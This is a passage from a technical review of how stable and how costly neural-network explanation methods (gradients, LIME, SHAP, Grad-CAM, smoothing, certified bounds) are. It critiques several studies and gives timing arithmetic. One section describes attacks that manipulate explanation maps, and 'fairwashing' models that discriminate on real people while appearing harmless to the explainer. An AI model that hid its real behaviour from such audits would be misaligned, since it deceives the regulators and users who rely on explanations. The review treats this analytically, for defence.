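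The combined score also needs careful reading because it uses (ρ + 1)/2 in place of ρ, which gives unrelated maps 0.5 for rank correlation. LIME's 0.58 on ImageNet corresponds to a ρ of only 0.16, though Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar read it as a comparatively well-preserved ranking. LIME also gives one score to a whole patch of the image. With about 100 patches, each score covers some 1,500 of the 150,528 values, so the "top 100" is an arbitrary choice among ties.

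The suite's scores are therefore weak evidence, including for its finding that Grad-CAM is the most stable of the four methods. The protocol is still a useful starting point for images if the tester realigns the maps, uses a classifier trained for the dataset, reports ρ itself and gives tied scores the same rank. Testing several sizes of each change would also help, because a brightness setting that leaves fewer than 1% of the pairs is too strong for testing explanations. The suite also doesn't include repeated runs on unchanged images, which are necessary for testing both LIME and GradientSHAP.

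## Why explanations move, and what stability tests have found

An explanation map can change between two nearly identical inputs for four reasons. The network's function may bend sharply between them. Its gradients may be noisy because the network has many layers. The explanation method may rely on random samples. Finally, the network may use different features for the two inputs, in which case a faithful map has to change. A stability score alone doesn't distinguish these causes, which need different responses. For example, taking more samples reduces random variation but doesn't make the function bend less.

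### Kinks and curvature

When the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient of a smooth function changes by about H·δ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly each slope changes. A linear function has H = 0, so its gradient map never moves. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, work through the next simplest case, f(x) = g(w·x), where g is a smooth curve. Every score then changes by the same proportion:

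(w·δ)·g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

The number of features matters only through w·δ. Suppose w has length 1 and its weights are equal in size across the 150,528 values of a colour image, so each is 1/388 or −1/388. If δ moves every value up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions cancel and w·δ is typically about ε in size, but it reaches 388·ε when each change has the same sign as its weight. This is why a directed search finds so much more instability than randomly perturbed copies do.

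The example is too simple to show the map's pattern changing while the output stays constant, because all the scores change by the same proportion and changing w·x also changes the output. The pattern can change this way only if the function has more than one such term. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the direction that changes the map most and the direction that changes the prediction most on 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, and found that the two can be at right angles.

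In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear piece of the function and jumps at the kinks between pieces. To analyse these jumps, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, replace ReLU with a rounded version:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β gives almost a ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle bend. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so the gradient can turn quickly only where the surface is strongly curved. For gradient maps scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

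‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ |λ_max|·d(x, x′) ≤ β·C·d(x, x′)

where λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface near x, C depends on the weights, and d is the length of the shortest path from x to x′ along the surface. The proof assumes that the gradient doesn't come too close to zero. On a strongly curved surface, this path can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs. For a true ReLU network β is infinite, so the theorem sets no limit at all. It only allows for large changes, though. Whether they occur in practice is a matter for experiments.

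### Gradients that grow noisier with depth

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, plotted the gradients of untrained networks with one number as input and one as output, using 256 evenly spaced inputs from −2 to 2. With one hidden layer of 200 units, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

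The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. In the networks that Balduzzi and colleagues analyse, a typical input activates half the units in each layer, and two typical inputs have a quarter of the units active in common, so half the units active for one input are also active for the other. Over L layers, only 1/2^L of the paths that contribute to one gradient also contribute to the other, and this fraction is the correlation between the two gradients. For 24 layers it is about 0.00000006.

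Residual networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The correlation between their gradients falls more slowly, as (3/4)^L for L layers, and is about 0.001 at 24 layers. With batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, the correlation falls only as about 1/√L.

These formulas apply to pairs of typical inputs. A stability test uses near copies, which share most of their active units, but the same counting gives a rough estimate. If 95% of the active units in each layer stay active after a small change, the correlation over 24 layers is 0.95^24, or about 0.29. Small differences in each layer compound into a large difference in the map.

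All of this describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) found that depth had little influence on how grainy the gradient maps of trained convolutional networks were. The paper measured graininess within each map, not how much the maps changed between inputs. Depth is therefore a plausible cause of instability in trained networks, but a less certain one than kinks.

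### Random sampling

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) give the clearest evidence about sampling. They explained the same inputs three times with each of six methods and measured the share of top features that two runs had in common. Like LIME, LEMNA fits simple models to randomly changed inputs, but it uses a mixture of several linear models.

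| System | What it examines | Top features compared | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Properties of Android apps | 10 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Mimicus+ | 135 properties of PDF files | 10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| DAMD | Instructions in Android apps | 50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| VulDeePecker | 50 tokens of source code | 10 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and LRP all scored 1 because they involve no random sampling. None of the perturbation methods reached 0.5. For VulDeePecker, two random choices of ten tokens out of 50 would overlap by 0.2 on average, so the perturbation methods did only about twice as well as chance.

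The very low scores for DAMD are partly due to the settings. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME and LEMNA 500 samples each, but an app in DAMD can have 520,000 features, and a regression on 500 samples cannot separate that many. Quadrupling the number of samples roughly halves the random error in an estimate, but adding samples soon becomes too slow for inputs of that size. The Mimicus+ scores are more worrying, since 500 samples are several times the number of features.

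Repeated runs can also agree when the explanations are uninformative. LIME and SHAP learn little when random changes to the input rarely alter the prediction. In Drebin+, only 31% of the harmless apps had at least 5% of their changed copies switch class. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. If it did so in every run, it would get a perfect score on a stability test.

### Real changes, and how to tell the causes apart

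Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient is correct both before and after their attacks, and that the network itself is fragile. This is right if the map is supposed to show the slopes at one exact point. But if a user reads the map as a list of the features that matter, the gradient's jump at a kink may be misleading.

A tester can narrow down the cause with four checks:

1. Explain the unchanged input several times to measure the random variation.
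2. Make the change to the input smaller. Under smooth curvature, the difference between the maps shrinks in proportion. At a single kink, it keeps its size until both inputs lie on the same side, and then disappears. If there are many kinks close together, it shrinks much more slowly than the change to the input.
3. Compute the map for the activations of a deeper layer instead of the pixels. If this map is steady while the pixel map moves, the noise arises in the layers between them.
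4. Remove the top features of each map from both inputs. If the network really uses different features, each removal should lower the output more for the input that the map belongs to. If there is no such pattern, the maps have changed more than the network's use of the features.

The last check removes features, and the network may behave oddly on the unusual inputs this creates. The check works best when several ways of replacing the removed features give the same result.

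### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced deliberate attacks on explanation maps in 2017. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each attack took 300 small steps, which aimed either to lower the scores of the original top pixels or to move the map's centre of mass. Of the altered images that kept the original prediction, the attack selected the one whose map had changed most.

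Even random changes of size 8 left an average overlap of less than 30% among the top 1,000 pixels for the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares activations with those for a reference input. This is a smaller change than it sounds, since 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of such an image, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that the overall shape of the maps hardly changed. The directed attacks were far more effective and could move the whole highlighted area, in one example from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients resisted these attacks best.

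Explanations based on training examples were also vulnerable. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction. After a directed change of size 8, on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five.

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and chose the new map in advance. Their search looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖E(x′) − T‖² + γ·‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

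where T is the target map and γ sets how strongly the search keeps the output constant. Because the second derivative of ReLU is zero, the search uses softplus, and the researchers then test the result on the original ReLU network. They did this for 100 images with each of six methods on VGG-16, using the map of another random photograph as the target. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals and their maps closely resembled the targets. No predicted class changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

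The six methods included guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺-rule, whose maps depend little on the deeper layers. A map can therefore be insensitive to depth and still easy to manipulate. *eXIAA* (2025) presents a more recent attack that also disrupts the map with changes people cannot see.

Other attacks alter the network instead of the input. Real data fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem from geometry to show that someone can keep a model's outputs on this surface and still freely choose its slopes perpendicular to the surface. Retraining can therefore give the model almost any gradient map. Both Warnecke and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey describe another attack, which exploits how the random samples of LIME and SHAP differ from real data. The model discriminates against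 real people but behaves harmlessly on the artificial samples. A stability test cannot rule out such manipulation, because the false explanation may be stable.

Sarpong and Commey overstate the effect of attacks on inputs. They write that these attacks can change the map by an arbitrarily large amount, and include Grad-CAM among the methods affected. Neither of the two studies they cite reports an attack on Grad-CAM, and both scale the maps before comparing them. A given ReLU network also has a finite number of linear pieces, so its gradient can change only by a limited amount.

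The practical danger depends on who could benefit from changing an explanation. Attacks on the input mostly need access to the network's weights, and Warnecke and colleagues point out that these attacks are hard to transfer from images to other data. For example, a yes-or-no feature of an app cannot change by a tiny amount, and altered program code may no longer run. Random variation is a more realistic worry than an attack for a hospital that explains a network's predictions on its own scans, but manipulation of the model matters more when a regulator will read a company's explanations.

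### Maps that change when the network is retrained

Two studies from 2026 keep the input fixed and change the network's weights. Both describe what they measure as stability, but it differs from stability under small changes to the input.

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 language models on each dataset, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the order of the training examples, which units are temporarily switched off during training, and the starting weights of the final classifier. They kept only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and texts that all these models labelled the same way. They explained the predictions with LRP, which involves no sampling, and correlated each model's map with the average map of the others.

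In the easiest task, the models distinguished ten-word sentences containing "John" from the same sentences containing "James". The correlation was close to 1, and the maps gave a high score only to the name. Shuffling the words lowered the correlation slightly. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. This makes sense because LRP can score only words that are present, and no word in these sentences was the reason for the prediction.

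A correlation of 0.7 with the average map is also higher than the correlation a user would find between two models' maps. If the models deviate from the average independently, that correlation is only about 0.7², or 0.49.

On real texts, the maps were more stable for astrophysics and mathematics abstracts than for French press articles that the models sorted into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts contain more telltale words. But the two tasks also differ in language, text length and underlying model, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

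In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. For the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), they trained only the final part of each network, and then they fine-tuned deeper parts of the rest as well. They compared the explanation maps from epochs 8 and 19 to measure how far the maps moved during fine-tuning, so their results don't show how the maps respond to small changes to an X-ray.

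Both explanation methods are variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in the grid by its own gradient. Grad-CAM++ weights whole channels using higher-order gradients. Elangovan and Ting scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, marked the area above 0.2, and divided the area marked in both epochs by the area marked in either. They used the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs.

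| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. These two networks swap first and second place, but ResNet50V2 is last under both methods, so the ranking does not completely reverse, although Elangovan and Ting say it does.

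A larger problem is that correlation and overlap can rank the networks differently in the same results. By correlation, ResNet50V2 comes first under both methods, and InceptionV3 comes last under LayerCAM, where it has the highest overlap. The ranking therefore depends on the measure at least as much as on the explanation method. Large marked areas could explain the conflict. If two unrelated maps each mark 87.5% of an image, their expected overlap is 0.875/(2 − 0.875), or 0.778, almost exactly the best score in the table. Measuring the marked areas would show whether this happened.

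The averages also depend heavily on tuberculosis, which has 4.2% of the images but gets 52.8% of the weight because Elangovan and Ting weight the classes to make up for their unequal sizes. At most 141 images thus determine more than half of each score.

Their main claim holds despite these problems because it barely depends on the experiment. A map depends on both the network and the method, so its stability does too. They sensibly advise naming the method and testing more than one before making a general claim. However, fine-tuning changes what a network computes, and a faithful map should change with it, so the low scores are not evidence of a fault. Loncour and colleagues also found that the random seed alone can change the maps, which is a reason to repeat such a comparison with several seeds.

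### Smoothing and its cost

SmoothGrad typically uses 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input, each needing a forward and a backward pass. Dombrowski and colleagues propose a faster method, β-smoothing, which keeps the trained weights but replaces ReLU with softplus while computing the explanation. It needs one forward and one backward pass. They prove that, for a single-layer network, it gives the same result as SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies and a suitable noise distribution. In the previous section's ReLU example, where two close inputs had very different gradients, softplus with β = 10 lowers the ratio from 71 to about 3.5.

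Dombrowski and colleagues applied both kinds of smoothing to manipulated images and recovered the original map. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but such attacks had much less effect.

In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) designed a method for explaining vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. They write each layer as F(x) = L(x)·x + b, where L(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. The derivative then has two parts: L(x), which is what the layer does to this input, and a term for how L changes with the input. DAVE drops the second term because it can be large and erratic. For example, if a layer has one input and L(x) = 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x), L always lies between 0.99 and 1.01, but near x = 1 the second term, 10x·cos(1000x), swings between about −10 and 10.

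This step would not help in a plain ReLU network, because L consists of weights and on-off switches. The second term is therefore already zero except at the kinks, where the jumps remain. DAVE also averages maps over small rotations, shifts and noise, after moving each map back into place. This makes the maps steadier under rotations and shifts almost by design, so a fair stability test of DAVE should include other changes, such as compression.

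### Training for lower curvature

Another approach is to train a network whose function bends less. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines three techniques. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduces the angles between the function's linear pieces. Softplus activations smooth the kinks where those pieces meet, and a penalty on the Hessian reduces curvature around the training data. With all three, the gradient map stayed almost constant under small changes to the input.

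Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately altered inputs correctly, can have a similar effect. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), a version of the paper by Yeh and colleagues, compares an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits with an adversarially trained one. Every explanation method tested gave more stable and more faithful explanations for the adversarially trained classifier, by the paper's measures.

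Retraining a network to make its explanations more stable produces a different network, so it cannot explain a decision that the original network has already made. The new network may also be less accurate or take longer to train. Mehrpanah and colleagues, for example, found that ReLU networks typically train faster than softplus ones. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that training for stability does not ensure that the network relies on sensible features, so it adds a second training goal that rewards explanations matching the features people consider relevant.

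### Certified bounds

Experiments can only show that nobody has found a change that breaks an explanation. A certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size does so. Earlier certificates covered one similarity score for the whole image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, in four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image 100 times and explain each copy.
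2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0.
3. Certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it has the same mark with a probability above τ. Otherwise, leave it undecided.
4. The certified marks then hold for every change to the image with a Euclidean length below R = σ·Φ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. The confidence level was 99.9%.

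Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. For maps of the input pixels, RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the results, had the most certified pixels, and LRP came second. The gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had almost none. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the methods' dependence on the size of the input values, but the plain gradient, which is not multiplied by the input, did just as badly. Noisy gradients are a better explanation, and are consistent with all the methods being more stable when applied to the network's final spatial layer.

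The guarantee covers only very small changes to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.10 spread evenly over 150,528 values alters each by 0.00026, less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues could change every value by 8 levels, a total length of about 12. The guarantee also covers only the averaged map with its top K% marked, not a single ordinary map.

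A high share of certified pixels can also be meaningless. At the final layer of ResNet-18, the gradient and guided backpropagation had some of the highest shares because they produced nearly the same grid pattern every time. When Anani and colleagues combined four images of different classes into one picture, these maps pointed to the right image no more often than chance. RISE and LRP did well on stability, on this pointing test, and on a test that removes the top pixels and measures how much the network's confidence falls. LRP's maps still need a separate check for depth-sensitivity, because some LRP rules lack it.

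*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, which tests whether adding features to an explanation changes the prediction, raises a related objection to certificates that smooth the classifier. They apply to the smoothed classifier, and stronger smoothing makes it less accurate. The paper instead samples random changes and counts how many leave the prediction the same. To estimate this share to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it needs

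N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738. The formula holds for any yes-or-no outcome, so a tester could also use it to estimate how often a map keeps its top features under random noise. It says nothing about the worst case, but it applies to the original network and works for changes of realistic size.

### Whether a smoothed map explains the right function

Averaging gradients and taking the gradient of an average give the same result:

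average of ∇f(x + noise) = ∇[average of f(x + noise)]

With many samples, SmoothGrad therefore approaches the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. Critics conclude that it explains the blurred network instead of the one in use. If the original network relies on fine detail that the blur removes, the smoothed map will not show it.

Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the original and blurred functions, summed over the data. Many methods do not specify their blurred function, so the researchers use a substitute, the difference between the expected frequency of each map and that of the plain gradient. Expected frequency is higher when a map contains more fine detail. The table gives the averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

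| | Small ReLU network | Same network with softplus | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency of the gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Gap for SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Gap for Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| Gap for integrated gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by about a quarter in the small ReLU network, but by only about 6% in ResNet-50. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the softplus network with that activation from the start. Its plain gradient was already smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network, and smoothing it further changed little. This supports their advice to smooth the network instead of the explanation.

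The substitute is a weak measure of faithfulness because it compares the amount of fine detail in two maps and ignores where the detail is. Moving a whole map to another part of the image leaves the gap at zero, though the explanation would then be wrong. So a small gap, such as the one for integrated gradients, is not evidence that a map is right. The measure also gives the plain gradient a gap of zero by definition, which is justified only if an explanation should show the slope at one exact point.

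Supporters of smoothing reject that assumption. A doctor wants to know which parts of a scan matter, and no one changes a scan by an infinitely small amount. Two scans of the same patient already differ by some noise, so the network's average behaviour over that noise is closer to what the doctor wants to know. Wróbel and colleagues likewise aim to explain what the network does to an input rather than how it responds to infinitely small changes.

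Some evidence supports this view. On handwritten digits, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* increased SmoothGrad's radius from 0.1 to 2.0. The maps became steadily more stable, while the error in predicting the effect of finite changes first fell and then rose, so only strong smoothing reduced faithfulness while increasing stability. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* also cites a proof that smoothing increases faithfulness under certain assumptions.

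*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) notes that no method can maximise faithfulness, stability, smoothness and simplicity together unless the function has the same gradient everywhere. Someone therefore has to choose how much to smooth. The argument for smoothing implies that the noise should match the variation the user expects in real inputs, such as the difference between two scans of one patient. It doesn't justify choosing the noise because the heatmap looks cleaner.

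It also helps to check the network's predictions on the noisy copies. If many predictions change, the noise is too strong, and the smoothed map mixes explanations of different decisions. The unsmoothed gradient is less stable, but it is better for investigating whether a network relies on single pixels or other fine detail.

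## Measuring what an explanation costs to compute

Researchers report the computing resources an explanation needs as a number of passes through the network, as memory, or as seconds on a particular machine. The number of passes is the same on any computer, and anyone can work it out before running the method. Memory use determines whether the method fits on a given graphics processor (GPU). The time in seconds shows how long a user waits, but it depends on the hardware, software and settings, so two papers can give very different times for the same method.

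### Counting forward and backward passes

The unit of computation here is one forward pass. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying its weight matrix by the incoming activations. During training, the backward pass requires two multiplications of that size in each layer, one to carry the gradient back to the previous layer and one to compute the gradient of the weights, so it counts as two units. An explanation doesn't change the weights, so it needs only the first of these multiplications. A program that switches off weight gradients can therefore produce a gradient map in about two units, including the forward pass. Many programs leave them on, so three units is the safer estimate.

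The gradient, gradient times input and the simpler forms of LRP each take one forward and one backward pass, or 3 units. Grad-CAM takes slightly less, because its backward pass stops at the chosen layer. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at every step, so 50 steps take 150 units, and SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies takes the same. Occlusion needs one forward pass for the original image and one for each hidden patch, so a 14 by 14 grid takes 197 forward passes.

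LIME and KernelSHAP both need one forward pass per sample. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for random subsets of features. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual defaults as 5,000 samples for LIME and 500 for SHAP.

Exact Shapley values need one forward pass for each of the 2^n subsets of the n features, or 1,048,576 passes for 20 features, if the program stores and reuses each output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the count without stored outputs as n·2^n, because the program then runs the network again for every feature. For 20 features that is about 21 million passes.

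| Method | Passes | Example | Units | Time at 10 ms a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | – | 3 | 0.03 s |
| Integrated gradients | N forward, N backward | 50 steps | 150 | 1.5 s |
| Occlusion | 1 forward, plus 1 per patch | 14 by 14 grid | 197 | 2.0 s |
| KernelSHAP | N forward | 500 samples | 500 | 5 s |
| LIME | N forward | 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 50 s |
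| Exact Shapley values | 2^n forward | 20 features | 1,048,576 | 2.9 hours |

A network can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP programs usually fill the gap with values from a set of background examples and average the outputs. With 100 background examples, 500 subsets take 50,000 forward passes instead of 500. The SHAP rows can leave out this factor, so a report of the computation required should include the size of the background set.

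Naudot and colleagues also describe an approximation for language models that needs fewer model calls. It slides a window of w neighbouring features along the input and computes Shapley values only within the window, keeping all the other features in place. With 20 features and a window of three, this takes at most 2³·18 = 144 calls if the program reuses the outputs within each window. However, the scores no longer add up to the change in output. In their example, a game of four features, the scores should total 2. Naudot and colleagues report a total of 1.25. Their algorithm, which keeps the features outside the window, actually gives 3.25, but neither total is 2, so their conclusion holds.

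Structural explanations don't fit this table. A network that computes its output from weighted concepts produces the explanation during the forward pass, so the extra computation is in training. Finding a circuit in an ordinary network can take a great many passes, but the same circuit may apply to many inputs.

### How the cost grows with input size and depth

The total computing time is the number of passes multiplied by the time per pass, and a larger input can increase both. If an image grows from 224 by 224 pixels to 448 by 448, a convolutional network does about four times as much work per pass. The gradient and integrated gradients need no more passes, so they take about four times as long. Occlusion with patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 784 patches instead of 196, so it takes about 16 times as long. The increase is larger in a transformer, because attention compares every patch with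 every other. Each added feature doubles the time needed to compute exact Shapley values, even if the time per pass stays the same.

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token has its own explanation. Explaining a 200-token answer can therefore take 200 maps.

Depth mostly affects how long each pass takes. Doubling the number of similar layers about doubles the time for a full pass, but the formulas for the number of passes stay the same. A deeper network may also have noisier gradients, in which case a method needs more steps or samples to reach the same accuracy.

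### What storing the activations costs

A program that only needs the output can discard each layer's activations once it has computed the next layer. A backward pass uses those activations again, so the program has to keep them all. In a network of 36 layers, each with 10 MB of activations, a forward pass alone holds about 20 MB at a time, for the input and output of the current layer. A forward pass followed by a backward pass holds 360 MB. Perturbation methods avoid this storage, so they can process more copies of an input at once.

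Checkpointing saves memory by recomputing some activations instead of storing them all. The program stores the activations of every sixth layer, which takes 60 MB. During the backward pass, it recomputes the layers in between, one group of six at a time, which takes up to another 60 MB. This reduces the total from 360 MB to about 120 MB but adds roughly one forward pass, so a gradient map takes 4 units of computation instead of 3. With the best spacing, memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. Wróbel and colleagues list this square-root growth for all seven methods they compare, but the memory needed for an ordinary backward pass grows in proportion to depth.

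All these figures are for one input and grow in proportion to batch size. Running the 50 steps of integrated gradients in one batch would take 50 × 360 MB, or 18 GB. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) used only 16 steps, in batches of eight, as a compromise between stable scores and memory on a 48 GB GPU.

The weights take up memory too. The largest model in that study has 70 billion weights, which fill 140 GB at two bytes each. Huang and Chan fitted it onto one 80 GB GPU by storing each weight in four bits, which takes about 35 GB. Rounding the weights to four bits changes the network slightly, so the maps explain the rounded network rather than the original.

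### The cost of a stability test

A stability test on 1,000 images with 10 perturbed copies of each needs 11,000 explanations, counting those of the originals. If each unit of computation takes 10 ms, the whole test takes five and a half minutes with the gradient, about 4.6 hours with 50-step integrated gradients (1.5 seconds per map), 6 hours with occlusion, and more than six days with LIME. With exact Shapley values on 20 features, it would take over three and a half years.

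The tester should first check the predictions on the 10,000 perturbed images, which takes less than two minutes, and then explain only the images that keep their prediction. If the retention rate is 30%, the tester has to compute 4,000 integrated gradients maps instead of 11,000, and the time falls to 1.7 hours.

A method that samples at random also needs repeated runs on the unchanged images, and ten extra runs on each would almost double the total computing time. A worst-case search takes far longer. With 200 trial points per image, the number Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed for most methods, the search would take three and a half days for integrated gradients.

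### Timing methods fairly

Pass counts leave out everything else that takes time, such as preparing masks or fitting LIME's linear model. They also ignore how well a GPU can run passes side by side. Measured times include all this, but they are comparable only under the same conditions:

1. Use the same GPU, numerical precision and software for every method, and name them.
2. Run a few explanations first and discard their times, because the first runs include loading code and reserving memory.
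3. Wait for the GPU to finish before starting and stopping the clock. A program hands work to the GPU and moves on, so a clock without this synchronisation may record only how long it took to hand the work over.
4. State the batch size, and whether the figure is latency or throughput.
5. Set each method's steps or samples so that all the methods have about the same approximation error.
6. Say what the clock includes, for example whether it covers loading the data.

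Latency is how long one user waits for one explanation, and throughput is how many explanations the machine completes in a given time. If explaining a batch of 32 images takes 0.64 seconds, the average is 0.02 seconds per explanation, but each user still waits at least 0.64 seconds. Latency matters to a doctor looking at one scan, while only throughput matters for a stability test.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, state their timing conditions unusually clearly. They synchronised the GPU, ran one warm-up image, and averaged over 100 images on VGG-16 with an RTX 3090. They excluded the time to load the network and data, and gave each method the largest batch that fitted. Their own method, FEI, which adjusts a set of masks in 500 steps, took 1.58 seconds per map. RISE took 6.34 seconds, and extremal perturbation, which also searches for a mask, took 33.50 seconds.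 FEI's 500 forward and backward passes make 1,500 units, so one unit took about 1 ms. A user who explains a single image would probably wait longer than 1.58 seconds, because these figures measure throughput.

The implementation can greatly affect how long an explanation takes to compute. In *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), Grad-CAM took 0.004 seconds on a convolutional network, while HiResCAM, a close variant that needs the same passes, took 0.019. The two had almost identical results on every quality measure, so the extra time did not improve the results and most likely comes from the code. The trained explainer proposed in the paper took 0.016 seconds per map in one table and 0.005 in another, though both figures are for one pass through the same kind of explainer. Differences of three to five times between fast methods are therefore weak evidence that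 one method inherently needs less computation.

Growth rates can also mislead, because methods with the same growth rate can take very different amounts of time. Wróbel and colleagues put LeGrad, a gradient method for vision transformers, in the same class as integrated gradients, with computation that grows with the number of steps. On the same transformer, Schinagl and colleagues measured 0.006 seconds for LeGrad and 0.251 seconds for integrated gradients, about 40 times as long.

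### Finding out how many steps or samples are enough

Integrated gradients approximates an average over a continuous line by averaging over N points, so its scores are approximate. A first check is whether the scores add up to the total that completeness requires. For ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 4) at (1, 6), with a baseline of (0, 0), the correct total is 4. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives a total of 3.2 with 5 steps, 3.73 with 15 and 3.91 with 45. Tripling the steps cuts the error to a third, which is typical of a function with a kink, while the error shrinks faster for smooth functions.

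A correct total doesn't guarantee correct scores, because errors can cancel out. For the function x1³ − x2³ at (1, 1), the exact scores are (1, −1). A single step gives (0.75, −0.75), which adds up to the correct total of 0, but each score is off by 0.25. Two steps give about (0.94, −0.94), and four give about (0.98, −0.98). The tester should also double the number of steps and measure how much the map changes, using the same distance as in the stability test. The number of steps is high enough when doubling it changes the map much less than the changes to the input do.

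For sampling methods, the random error falls only with the square root of the number of samples. In the ReLU example, x1 contributes 0 or 2, depending on the order, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of its Shapley value from 100 random orders typically misses by 0.1, and reducing this to 0.01 takes 10,000 orders. A short trial is enough to plan the sample size:

N = N₀ · (s / t)²

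Here s is the standard deviation of a score between repeated runs with N₀ samples, and t is the standard deviation the tester will accept. If s is 0.04 with 500 samples and t is 0.01, the method needs 8,000 samples. The formula covers only random error. If a method is biased, for instance because its linear model fits badly, its scores converge to the wrong values as samples are added.

With few features, exact computation can take fewer forward passes than sampling. Running all 1,024 subsets of ten features takes about as many passes as sampling 100 random feature orders. LIME draws 5,000 samples by default, more than the 4,096 subsets of 12 features, so at that size a program could run every subset once and have no sampling error.

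The number of samples a method appears to need also depends on the measure used. Wróbel and colleagues used 50 samples for their method, DAVE, because their evaluation measures did not improve beyond that. Those measures are averages over many images, and an average can level off while individual maps still change from run to run, so a stability test should also check each map.

### Recent timings for language models

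Huang and Chan timed explanations of how two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, classified movie reviews. Each model had to answer with a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". The last column shows how long a stability test with 11,000 explanations would take, based on the Llama times.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | 11,000 explanations on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.31 s | 0.32 s | 0.9 hours |
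| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 s | 0.38 s | 1.0 hours |
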